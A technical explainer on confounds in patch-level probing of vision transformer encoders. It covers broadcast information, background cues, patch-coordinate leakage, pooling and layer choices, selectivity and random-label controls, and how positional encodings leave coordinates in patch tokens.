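# Confounds in patch-level probing of vision encoders: broadcast information, background cues and patch-coordinate leakage

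## What a probe on object patches measures

Patch-level probing tests what a vision encoder represents about the objects in an image. A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into features, which are long lists of numbers that other software can use, such as a classifier, a robot controller or the language model behind a chatbot that accepts pictures. Nobody designs these features by hand or can interpret them by eye, so researchers freeze the encoder and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the features from the patches an object covers. The probe learns to predict a property of the object, such as its category or colour. If it does well on new images, researchers commonly conclude that the encoder represents that property.

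The conclusion often goes further than the experiment supports, because the way the encoder produces features leaves those at an object's location with information about more than the object.

### From pixels to patch tokens

Most current encoders are vision transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for translating text, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and handles each patch as a text model handles a word. For example, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a red mug on a desk becomes a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns, or 196 patches. The mug covers four of them, in rows 9 and 10 and columns 7 and 8. Those four positions are the mug's *footprint*.

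Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns them into a vector of fixed length, and a stack of layers (12 in the base-size model) then updates that vector. A patch's vector at a given layer is called a *patch token*. At the start, the only part of the picture that affects a mug token is its own patch of 256 pixels. Attention lets the token depend on the whole picture by the last layer.

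In an attention step the layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. Stacked as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they give

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)V,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every query with every key. The softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and each weight sets how much of another token's value goes into the sum. For one of the mug tokens the outcome is a weighted average over all tokens in the image, its own included, and the layer adds a linear transformation of this average to what the token already held. Each layer runs several such operations, or heads, side by side. If all the weights were equal, the mug's four patches would supply about 2% of the average and the rest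 of the scene the other 98%. Trained models are nowhere near equal weights, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues did find heads in the lowest layers that already attended to most of the image.

The other half of each layer is a small network, the MLP, that processes each token on its own, so information can pass between patches only through attention. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trained a very small vision transformer without attention blocks, so that it processed every patch alone and pooled the results at the end. It reached 69.2% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, against 78.2% for the same design with attention. Single patches evidently hold a good deal of information about what a picture shows, but attention makes this harder to probe by mixing it with information from other patches.

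Attention also doesn't depend on the order of the patches. Shuffling them only shuffles the resulting averages, so designers have to supply position separately. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main ways of doing this. *Absolute position encoding* adds a learned vector for each patch's position to its patch vector once, before the first layer, which makes position part of the token from then on. *Rotary position encoding* rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. This changes the attention weights without changing the values or adding anything to the token. Under both schemes, a simple classifier can recover a patch's coordinates from its token, in some models almost without error.

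Many vision transformers add a *class token* that corresponds to no patch. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information from the patches through attention, and the model uses the resulting summary for its prediction. Patches attend to the class token too, so a summary of the whole image can also reach a patch that shows only bare wall. SigLIP encoders have no class token and instead pool the patch tokens at the end, but their patches still attend to one another.

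### Training families

Encoders with the same architecture can contain quite different information in their patch tokens, depending on their training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their supervised encoder on labelled images and attached the classifier to the class token, so no label applied to an individual patch.

DINO and its successors train without labels, using self-distillation. A "teacher" network produces pseudo-labels from altered views of an image, and a "student" network learns to match them (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, 2026). DINOv2 also learns to predict the content of masked patches, which gives the patch tokens their own training target.

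CLIP learns from about 400 million image–caption pairs, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Training pulls the features of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. SigLIP uses the same kind of data, but its loss scores each image–caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) calls this a "pairwise sigmoid loss". The masked autoencoder (MAE) uses no text and instead learns to reconstruct the pixels of randomly hidden patches, as *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) describes.

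These differences in training loss affect what a patch probe is likely to find. A loss that compares a whole image with a label or a caption doesn't directly train a patch token to describe its own patch, so a token on the desk may just as well hold part of a summary of the whole image. Reconstruction, by contrast, requires local detail, and it also requires position because the model has to fill in a particular square.

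### A probe for "mug"

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe and compared it to a thermometer: an instrument that takes a reading at one place in a network and does not disturb the network itself. For the mug, let $S$ be the four positions of the footprint and $x_i$ the patch token at position $i$ in some late layer. The probe takes the mean of the four tokens and applies a linear map to it:

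$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i\in S}x_i,\qquad \hat{y}=\operatorname{softmax}(W\bar{x}+b).$$

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 photographs with a mug and 1,000 with some other object, marks each object's footprint, fits $W$ and $b$ on half of each set, and gets 90% accuracy on the other half.

A probe's accuracy depends on the encoder, the photographs, the probe itself and the *readout*, which is the rule that specifies which image, layer and patches supply the probe's input and how to pool them. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports that changing only the readout of a frozen encoder raised accuracy on one task from near chance to near perfect.

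Alain and Bengio point out that each layer of a network can only keep or lose the information about the input that the previous layer held, though the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth. In ResNet-50, an older network without attention, their probe's error fell from 99% on raw pixels to 31% near the output. The limit on information applies to a layer as a whole, but four of its 196 tokens can gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from the other 192. So when a probe on the footprint detects a mug, the information may have come from the mug, from somewhere else in the image, or from the grid.

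An informal sum helps to keep these sources apart. Write a late-layer patch token as

$$x_i\approx c_i+e_i+p_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the patch's own content, $e_i$ is information that attention has brought from elsewhere, and $p_i$ is the patch's position. The sum is an aid to thought and not a theorem. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, do write down a transformer in which something close to it holds exactly. There, each new patch token equals the old one, plus a share of the class token, plus shares of the patch tokens. To get that far they leave out the MLP, the normalisation and the learned projections. A real encoder has all of these, and they blend the terms. The patch's own content also affects which other patches its token draws on, and under rotary encoding there is no position vector to point to. Nor is this the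 only way to cut a token up. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, assume a "feature" part and a "binding" part, where binding records which patches belong to the same object.

*Object evidence* is information that comes from the object's own pixels and sits at the object's patches, even if attention has moved it from one of those patches to another. It excludes information from outside the object's footprint. For example, a patch that shows only smooth red glaze could belong to a mug, a kettle or a letterbox, and its token may come to indicate "mug" only after attention has brought in information about the handle from the next patch. That information still counts as object evidence because the handle is part of the mug.

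Averaging the four tokens does little to remove scene-level or positional information. It weakens whatever is specific to one token and preserves whatever they share, such as a scene summary. Position also remains, because the average of four neighbouring positions is the centre of the footprint.

### Other ways to reach 90 percent

The 90% could come from object evidence or from *broadcast information*, which is information about one part of the image that attention has copied into patch tokens elsewhere. Suppose the encoder has copied the information that there is a mug into tokens all over the picture. (*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect, with information about the order of objects spread across background tokens.) The probe on the footprint then scores 90%, and so does a probe on four patches of wall. The encoder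 has detected the mug, and the information did start from the mug's pixels, but the accuracy doesn't show that the encoder keeps this information at the mug. If a bug in the annotation code shifted every footprint five columns to the left, the researcher might never notice. Copying can also bring in information about other objects. If there is a second mug on a shelf behind the first, the footprint tokens may carry information about the wrong mug.

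A *background cue* is scene content outside the object that predicts the label and would still predict it if the object were painted out. Suppose that nine in ten of the mug photographs show a desk or a kitchen counter, and only one in ten of the others do. A probe that detected only these surfaces would score 90%. Information about a desk can enter the mug's footprint through attention, and some is there from the start, because a round mug does not fill its square patches and the corners show desk. A background cue carried in by attention is also broadcast information, so the two categories overlap.

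*Patch-coordinate leakage* occurs when a probe succeeds because of the row and column of the patches rather than what they show. Photographers tend to put mugs low in the frame. If nine in ten mug footprints lie in the lower half of the grid, and nine in ten of the other footprints (clocks, lamps, picture frames) lie in the upper half, a probe that reads only the row scores 90% without using the mugs' appearance. As *What DINO saw* (2026) notes, any classifier trained on features that contain position in linear form can fit to it. The problem is severe when the property is itself spatial. If the researcher chose the patches because the mug is there, a probe for the mug's location has the answer in its input. In *Sparse Groundings*, a benchmark for such claims, a blank image read at the same patches did at least as well as the object.

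Real datasets will usually contain some of each, along with genuine object evidence, and the accuracy gives no hint of the proportions.

### Decodable, local, used

Researchers cite accuracies like this one to support claims of quite different strength. The weakest is that the information is *decodable*, meaning that a linear classifier can use these features to tell mug photographs from the rest. The 90% accuracy is good evidence for this claim, provided that the probe has not just memorised its training set. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a well-known check for memorisation, in which researchers retrain the probe on random labels and subtract its new accuracy from the original. The difference is called selectivity.

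High selectivity does not rule out these confounds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. But the mug probe that detects desks scores 90% on the true labels and about 50% on random labels, because desks do not predict random labels. Its selectivity is therefore about 40 points, although it has detected no mugs. The survey also warns that probes can work from features that merely correlate with the target, and for object patches this warning is more useful than its claim about selectivity.

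Most studies of object patches aim for a stronger claim, that the information *comes from the object and is held at its patches*. Background cues and patch coordinates undermine the claim that it comes from the object, and broadcast information undermines the claim that it is held at the object's patches, even when the object is its source. A higher score at those patches cannot settle either part, since a probe that got better at detecting a background cue, such as a desk, would also score higher. Settling them requires a comparison with another readout, in which the object is missing or the patches lie elsewhere.

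The third claim is that the model *uses* the information when it produces its output. A probe's success does not establish this, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so it can succeed on information that plays no part in the model's predictions. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. At middle layers that encode the relevant information, the experimenters replaced a model's internal state at one token position with the state from an input that had a different correct answer. The model's answer changed in 0 of 50 cases for one model, 0 of 44 for another, and at most 1 of 50 for the third. These results do not show that the models ignore the information, because each swap changed only one position and copies at other positions could have kept the old answer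 in place. In the third model, a swap at a single attention head did change the answer 26% of the time.

The information a model uses doesn't have to be local to the object. A model might rely heavily on the desk, or on a summary of the mug spread across the wall patches, and ignore good evidence at the mug itself. Claims about where information is located and whether the model uses it therefore need separate tests.

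Much of the interest in these probes comes from questions that only the stronger claims can answer. One is grounding, or whether a system's word or internal signal for a thing is connected to that thing in the world. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) uses the instruction "Pick up the red mug" and observes that an agent's success may depend on an incidental cue. If the cue is the desk, the agent will look competent until someone puts the mug on the floor. Localisation is even more fragile. If the wall tokens carry the same information as the mug tokens, scoring all 196 patches with the mug probe will not show where the mug is.

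Interpretability researchers can draw broad conclusions about how a network works internally from patch probes. Li and colleagues decoded whether two patches belong to the same object with over 90% accuracy and concluded, with support from further experiments, that the ability to bind features into objects emerges naturally in pretrained vision transformers. Practical work also relies on information being local. An engineer who wants to delete "mug" from a model's view of a scene will naturally edit the four tokens the mug covers. If the other 192 hold copies, the output may not change, and the engineer may conclude that the model never used the information.

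## Choosing the patches, the pooling rule and the probe

The researcher has to choose a layer, a set of patches, a way to pool them, a type of probe, a data split and a metric before scoring the mug probe. Any of these choices can raise or lower the score without changing what the encoder represents.

### The layer

Most studies probe the output of the last layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested this default with nearly 90,000 probes of 15 vision encoders on 18 image-classification datasets. They averaged all patch tokens and compared the last layer's output with the outputs of all other layers and with intermediate results inside each layer, such as the MLP's hidden activations. Probing the best location beat the default by up to 10 percentage points. The average gain was 4.4 points for a large supervised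 vision transformer, compared with 1.7 for a DINOv3 encoder of the same size.

Odonnat and colleagues call these "oracle" gains because they picked each best location by its test accuracy, which inflates the result. In the mug experiment, with 1,000 test photographs and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 0.95 points. If 12 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 1.5 points too high on average. Real layers make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the layer on separate validation images.

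Performance on spatial tasks often peaks before the last layer. In *SpaRRTa* (2026), a benchmark of spatial relations, accuracy peaked at layers 18 and 20 of 24. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar peak for depth estimation and tracking, although the last layer was only slightly worse.

Encoders that classify from a class token need more care. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) point out that in most such classifiers the training loss does not affect the last layer's patch tokens, because the classifier never uses them. They therefore use the layer before. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) probed each patch of a supervised ViT-B/16 for whether an object contour crosses it. The probes' average precision, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well they rank contour patches above the rest, was 0.833 at layer 5 but 0.617 at layer 12, close to the 0.593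 from the same architecture with random weights. Sanghavi attributes the drop to the last layer specialising in classification, but a simpler explanation may be that nothing in training required that layer's patch tokens to be useful.

### From a mask to a set of patches

Annotators outline objects in pixels, and the researcher has to convert each outline, or mask, into patches. The *any-overlap* rule takes every patch that the mask touches. The *majority* rule takes only patches with more than half their pixels inside the mask.

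Suppose a square tile 38 pixels wide lies on a grid of 16-pixel patches, with its top left corner on a patch corner. The tile touches nine patches. It fills four of them, covers 37.5% of each of another four, and covers 14% of the last. The any-overlap rule selects all nine, and 37% of the pixels in them are background. The majority rule selects the four full patches, which contain no background but miss 29% of the tile. If the tile moves five pixels right and five down, the majority rule selects five patches in a plus shape, so the number of patches can change with how the same object lines up with the grid.

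A researcher can check whether the background in the border patches matters by repeating the probe with only fully covered patches. If the score holds, the probe works without the border patches. A drop is harder to interpret because the border patches also contain the object's outline, which is evidence about the object itself. Small objects may have no fully covered patches. Both rules, with and without border patches, also leak the object's coordinates. A researcher can measure this leakage by reading the same patches from a blank image.

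### How pooling reveals size

Pooling can leak a label even when the tokens contain nothing about the object. Suppose every token is the sum of a vector $\mu$, which is the same for all patches in all images, and independent random noise $\varepsilon_i$ with mean zero and typical length $\nu$. For an object that covers $k$ patches, the expected squared lengths of the sum and the mean are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_i\Big\rVert^2=k^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+k\nu^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big\lVert\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_i\Big\rVert^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\nu^2}{k}.$$

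With $\lVert\mu\rVert=1$ and $\nu=6$, a mug of 4 patches and a sofa of 36 give these values:

| | k = 4 | k = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum: shared part | 4 | 36 |
| Sum: noise part | 12 | 36 |
| Sum: typical length | 12.6 | 50.9 |
| Mean: shared part | 1 | 1 |
| Mean: noise part | 3 | 1 |
| Mean: typical length | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Under sum pooling, a linear probe can detect object size because the component along $\mu$ is about 4 for mugs and 36 for sofas. If the noise spreads evenly over 768 dimensions, it changes that component by only 0.4 for mugs and 1.3 for sofas, so the probe separates the two almost perfectly.

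Mean pooling makes the leak harder for a probe to use. The noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, but the average pooled vector is $\mu$ for both objects, so logistic regression cannot tell them apart. An MLP probe still can, because the pooled vectors differ in length. Scaling every pooled vector to unit length, a common preprocessing step, makes the leak available to a linear probe too, because the component along $\mu$ is then about 0.32 for mugs and 0.71 for sofas.

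Neighbouring patches in real images tend to look alike, so patches are not independent. If the noise in any two patches has a correlation of 0.2, the noise part of the mean falls only from 3.8 to 2.8, and the leak is weaker but still present.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) found this effect in sentence embeddings. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, they averaged the word vectors of a sentence and trained a classifier to predict which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into. Its accuracy was 45% to 65%, depending on the number of dimensions in the vectors, against 20% for always guessing the most common range. When they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy fell only slightly, because the classifier could still use the norm of the averaged vector, which shrinks as the sentence grows.

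The remedy is to pool the same number of patches, $k$, for every object, in both classes and in every control. *Sparse Groundings*, which lists the evaluator's own pooling rule among its confounds, compares all its readouts at the same patch count. The smallest object in the study limits $k$ to the number of patches it covers. Drawing patches with replacement to reach a larger $k$ does not work, because repeated tokens do not reduce the noise in the average. A compact block is also better than scattered patches, whose noise averages out faster because they are less alike. The share of object pixels in the pooled patches should match too, since four patches from a sofa may all lie inside it while four from a mug all straddle its edge.

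### How pooling hides an object

Pooling can also make the opposite error, by burying information that the tokens do hold. Michalkiewicz and colleagues designed their foveated probe to detect this. They froze a SigLIP encoder, took the 729 patch tokens of its last layer, and varied only the readout. Two readouts were global: the mean of all 729 tokens, and the summary vector that SigLIP itself produces. The *foveated* readout is a weighted mean,

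$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{729}\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha=\operatorname{softmax}(s),\qquad s_i=\frac{\operatorname{LN}(x_i)^{\top}q}{T},$$

where LN standardises each token, $q$ is a learned query vector and $T$ sets how sharply the weights concentrate. Training fits $q$ together with the probe from the class labels alone, without any information about where the target is. An *oracle* readout, which serves as an upper bound, averages the tokens that overlap the annotated target.

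In the main task, each image shows one small target on a white canvas among 10 to 50 other objects. The target is a circle or an upright triangle, in red, yellow or purple, and the probe has to classify the combination. Some of the other objects share the target's colour and some share its shape, but none has any of the six target combinations. For the test, the experimenters also made copies in which the target swaps its colour or shape (or both) with other objects. This changes the right answer but keeps the number of objects of each colour and of each shape the same. Paired accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the probe gets both versions right, so chance is 1 in 36.

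Two further tasks varied the design. One used only black objects and asked for the target's shape. The other, derived from the GQA dataset of annotated photographs, asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind in one picture, such as "the above animal" and "the below animal". There, the text of the question determined the query vector. The paired accuracies, in percent, were:

| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only | Colours in photographs |
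|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.8 | 25 | 1 |
| Question text only | – | – | 2.3 |
| SigLIP summary | 3.2 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| Mean of all patches | 3.5 | 58.9 | 4.3 |
| Foveated | 93.5 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Oracle | 99.3 | 97.9 | 33.0 |

When the coloured target appeared alone, every readout scored at least 99.6%, so the global readouts failed because of the clutter. The pattern also held for CLIP and SigLIP 2, and for both linear and MLP probes.

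Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain the failure by dilution. If an edit to the target changes $M$ of the $N$ tokens by $\Delta\bar{x}$ on average and leaves the others alone, the mean of all tokens changes by only

$$\Delta z\approx\frac{M}{N}\,\Delta\bar{x}.$$

The target is about 28 pixels wide and each patch is 14, so the target overlaps about nine of the 729 tokens. Averaging over all the tokens shrinks the change in the target's tokens by a factor of 81, and its square by about 6,600. A probe could compensate with larger weights if nothing else varied, but dozens of other objects also change the mean.

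The paper measures this with a *nuisance-to-signal ratio*. The nuisance is the variance of the pooled vector across versions of a scene that keep the target but change the other objects. The signal is the mean squared change in the vector when the target's label changes. For the mean of all patches, the ratio rose from 7.0 with 10 to 19 distractors to 15.4 with 40 or more, while for the foveated readout it stayed near 0.3. Changing the other objects moves the vector as far as changing the target's label when the ratio is 0.5, because the mean squared difference between two random versions is twice their variance. The paper instead treats 1.0 as the point where nuisance outweighs signal.

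Dilution is probably only part of the explanation. The derivation assumes that tokens outside the target barely change, which fails if attention broadcasts information about the target. The swaps also break this assumption, because when the target turns from red to yellow, another object turns from yellow to red, and the two changes partly cancel in the global mean. In the shape-only task, only the target changed, which may be partly why the global readouts did clearly better than chance there.

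The main text describes the oracle for the photographs as a pool of the frozen tokens inside the target's box, but according to the appendix, the box was cropped from the image, stretched to full size and passed through the encoder. If the appendix is right, the encoder received an enlarged object without its surroundings, so the 33% is not an upper bound on the information in the original tokens.

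The study shows that a low score from a global average is poor evidence that an encoder lacks information about an object. A learned selector's high score does not show that the information is only at the object, because training does not force the selector to weight the target's own patches. It could score equally well by weighting a token elsewhere that holds a copy of the answer.

### Probe capacity and random labels

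A more powerful probe can extract more information but also memorise more. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced selectivity to distinguish extraction from memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Their *control task* assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed on new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

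A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. With ten hidden units, the MLP still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

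A linear probe is the natural starting point for patches too. Sanghavi's linear probes did about as well as MLPs with 257 times as many parameters, and predicted depth better. But even a linear probe can memorise its training labels. In 768 dimensions it can almost always fit a random labelling of 1,000 photographs perfectly, so its training accuracy is worthless as evidence.

Vision studies often replace the control task with a plain shuffle of the labels, which is a much weaker test of memorisation. In the control task, words from the training set reappear in the test set with the same tags, so memorising them raises test accuracy. With shuffled labels, the training photographs don't reappear in the test set, so accuracy stays at chance however large the probe is.

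A shuffle can still catch errors in the experimental pipeline. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a vision-language model had received a real image or noise, and they reached 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe, trained on real images with random labels, averaged 48% to 49% in each of three models and did not exceed 53% at any layer. This shows that the procedure does not find a difference between arbitrary sets of inputs.

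A shuffled-label control does not rule out reliance on position or background. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffled the training labels of an image classifier probe, found accuracy near chance, and took this as support for the conclusion that the probes "do not exploit spurious correlations or structural artifacts". That doesn't follow, because a probe that relied entirely on such cues, such as a mug probe that actually detects desks, would also fall to chance when trained on shuffled labels.

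A control can detect whether a probe uses position if it keeps the link between position and label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls for language models. The first assigns one fixed random label to all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe can predict the labels only by working out the position. The second shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position.

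Both ideas also apply to patches. Suppose again that nine in ten mugs lie in the lower half of the frame and nine in ten of the other objects lie in the upper half. If the researcher shuffles labels only within each half, nine in ten footprints in the lower half still have the label "mug". A probe that reads only the row then scores 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. With an ordinary shuffle, its selectivity would be 40 points. The same method works for background if the researcher can sort the photographs by type of scene and shuffle labels within each type.

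Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random tags don't isolate the probe's own contribution, because the representation may contain each word's identity, which is what the control task requires. Similarly, a patch probe that does well on a position control shows that the tokens carry position, but not necessarily that the probe is too large.

### Untrained encoders

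Another baseline is to run the same probe on an encoder with random weights, which shows how much of the score depends on training the encoder. In Sanghavi's contour task, the random network reached an average precision of about 0.60 and the trained one 0.833. A random ranking would score about 0.34, the share of contour patches in the test set, so roughly half of the improvement over chance came without training the encoder. For depth in indoor photographs, the mean error was 0.875 metres with the trained network and about 1.07 with the random one. Sanghavi suggests that the random network does well because of position, since the bottom of an indoor photograph is usually closer to the camera. This is plausible, but a regression on each patch's row and column alone would have tested it.

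Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show how much a random-encoder baseline depends on the probe's settings. They used linear regression to recover the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes from DINOv3's class token. The trained encoder explained 91% of the variance and a random one 66%. With a fixed penalty on the size of the regression weights, the random encoder explained only 33%. Its features vary far less than the trained encoder's, so the same penalty constrained its regression much more. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the penalty separately for each encoder.

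The choice of images matters at least as much. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple rendered objects, the trained and random encoders tied at 96%, and a regression on the raw pixels of shrunken images reached 99.8%. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the trained encoder explained 39% of the variance and the random one 7%. Kutluozen and colleagues also found that a random encoder matched the trained one on the position, size and skin colour of a cartoon face, but failed on the shape of its eyes and mouth. Position, size and colour are popular targets for controlled tests of object patches, but success on them is the weakest evidence of what an encoder learned in training.

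A clear gap over the untrained encoder shows that training made the property easier to decode, but not where the decoded information comes from. Training also makes an encoder better at recognising desks, so the mug probe that detects desks would probably pass this test easily.

### Splits and metrics

Patches from one photograph must all go into the same split. If attention has spread a summary of the scene across the tokens, a probe trained on some patches of a photograph can use that summary to match the others to the same photograph and repeat its label. Michalkiewicz and colleagues keep both questions about a picture in the same split, and Kutluozen and colleagues do the same with two drawings of one layout. Error bars should also be computed over photographs, not patches, since Sanghavi's 39,200 test patches for the contour task come from only 200 scenes.

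Accuracy is misleading when one label is common. Sanghavi counts a patch as positive if any of its pixels lies on a contour, which makes 32% of patches positive, so a probe that always predicts "no contour" is right 68% of the time. Average precision avoids this problem, but its chance level equals the share of positives, which depends on the overlap rule, so scores from studies with different rules are not comparable. When categories differ in size, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies within each category) has a fixed chance level. When a probe takes pairs of patches, such as those Li and colleagues form from 64 random patches per image, the pairs need to be balanced by the distance between patches as well as by label.

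When a researcher can edit the images, paired accuracy is a stricter test than any of these. In the foveated study, a probe on the global mean named the coloured target correctly 44.8% of the time in scenes with 40 or more distractors, against a chance level of 16.7%. But its answers followed the mix of shapes in the whole scene. Accuracy rose by 28.4 points when the number of distractors with the target's shape went from one to three, and fell by 24.9 points when the number with the other target shape increased by the same amount. On the altered pairs, which hold the mix of shapes constant, the probe's accuracy was 3.5%.

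## Measuring how much position the patch tokens carry

A mug probe can use position only if the tokens carry the patches' coordinates and those coordinates predict the label. The first condition depends on the encoder and the second on the photographs, so a researcher has to measure both.

### How an added vector stays in the token

Under absolute encoding, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ enters the first layer as

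$$x^{(0)}=Eu+p_{r,c},$$

where $u$ holds the patch's pixel values, $E$ is the learned linear map and $p_{r,c}$ is the learned vector for that position. Since every layer only adds to the token, the position vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it or other information swamps it.

A 14 by 14 grid of patches has 196 position vectors. These can easily be linearly independent in 768 dimensions, and if they are, a linear probe on the early tokens can express any function of position. It can learn "near the centre" or "in one of these eleven patches" as easily as "low in the frame".

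### How relative offsets turn into absolute position

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. For one pair, with the query at column $m$ and the key at column $n$, the contribution to the attention score is

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^{\top}(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q^{\top}R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k,$$

where $R_{\alpha}$ is a rotation by the angle $\alpha$. The result depends on the offset $n-m$ and on neither column by itself. On a grid without edges, every patch would have the same set of offsets to other patches, and attention could not distinguish one column from another.

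A patch in the first column of an image has no left neighbour. Suppose a simplified attention head gives equal scores to the class token, the patch itself and its left and right neighbours, and negligible scores to everything else. For a patch inside the grid, the class token's weight is 1/4. A patch in the first or last column has one fewer neighbour, so the weight rises to 1/3 and its token takes in more of the class token. In the next layer, this difference changes the tokens of patches in the second column, which have an edge patch as a neighbour, and position information spreads inward layer by layer. A head that favours only the left neighbour would also distinguish the left edge from the right.

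A blank image would show no position in a rotary encoder that has no class token or other extra tokens, even if the encoder's tokens carry position in real photographs. All patches of a uniform image start out identical, and because the softmax weights add up to one, any weighted average of identical values is that same value. The tokens therefore stay identical through every layer, whatever the rotations. In images with varied content, tokens can come to differ by position. For example, a token near the edge averages over fewer neighbours, so its average is noisier, and an MLP can turn that difference in noise into one that a linear probe detects.

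To test directly what rotary encoding can do, *What DINO saw* trains a single attention layer to output each token's coordinates from one fixed grid of random inputs. The layer succeeded with either absolute or rotary encoding and failed with no encoding.

### Shuffling the content while position stays put

A position probe can succeed on ordinary photographs without relying on position encoding, because a patch of blue sky is probably near the top. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, measured how large this effect can be using SSDC, the rank correlation between how similar two patch tokens are and how close they lie on the grid. Untrained transformers with no position encoding scored 0.57 to 0.64 because neighbouring patches look alike.

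Mannes randomly shuffled the patches before the first layer but kept each grid slot's position signal in place, so any remaining spatial structure must come from the position encoding. In models trained without position encoding, SSDC fell to near zero.

Mannes and colleagues applied the same shuffle to pretrained encoders and trained linear probes to predict each token's exact position out of 196, where chance is 0.5%. The table gives the probes' accuracy (%) for four 12-layer encoders with absolute position encoding.

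| Layers completed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 100.0 | 95.1 | 44.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| AugReg (labels, strong augmentation) | 99.9 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 66.9 | 35.3 |
| Sharpness-aware training (labels) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
| DINO (no labels) | 96.6 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 68.8 |

Position is almost perfectly decodable from the early layers of all four encoders. By the last layer, its decodability ranges from 8% to 91% among the three encoders trained with labels, so supervision is a poor guide to how much position an encoder's late tokens carry.

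To find out how the tokens hold this information, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens after two layers. It rebuilds each token as a weighted sum of 64 vectors, or features, from a learned dictionary of 3,840. In the supervised ViT-B, about 20 features responded to location regardless of what the patch showed. Most covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands tiled the grid.

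When the autoencoder rebuilt the tokens with nothing removed, the probe predicted the exact position 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 95.9% with four of the positional features set to zero, 60.5% with eight, and 22.9% with all 20. With 20 random features removed instead, it was 99.1%. Most features in the dictionary are rarely active, which makes random ones a weak control, but removing random features that were as active as the positional ones made no difference either. The row and column features were largely separate. After the row features were removed, a regression explained about 51% of the variance in the row coordinate, down from 99%, while the result for the column coordinate barely changed.

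Removing these 20 features does not remove all the positional information. The autoencoder never reconstructs a token exactly, and the part it misses also carries position. When the experimenters added that part back after removing the features, the probe recovered to 67% in the supervised model and to as much as 93% in AugReg.

### Border, interior and recovery in rotary encoders

Mannes and colleagues also tested four rotary encoders, including DINOv3, and the results fit the edge mechanism. After four layers, row and column probes were right 95% to 100% of the time for patches on the relevant edge, but only 14% to 56% of the time in the middle of the grid (chance is 7%). Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the edge, and was still higher at the edge in layers near the end of the network.

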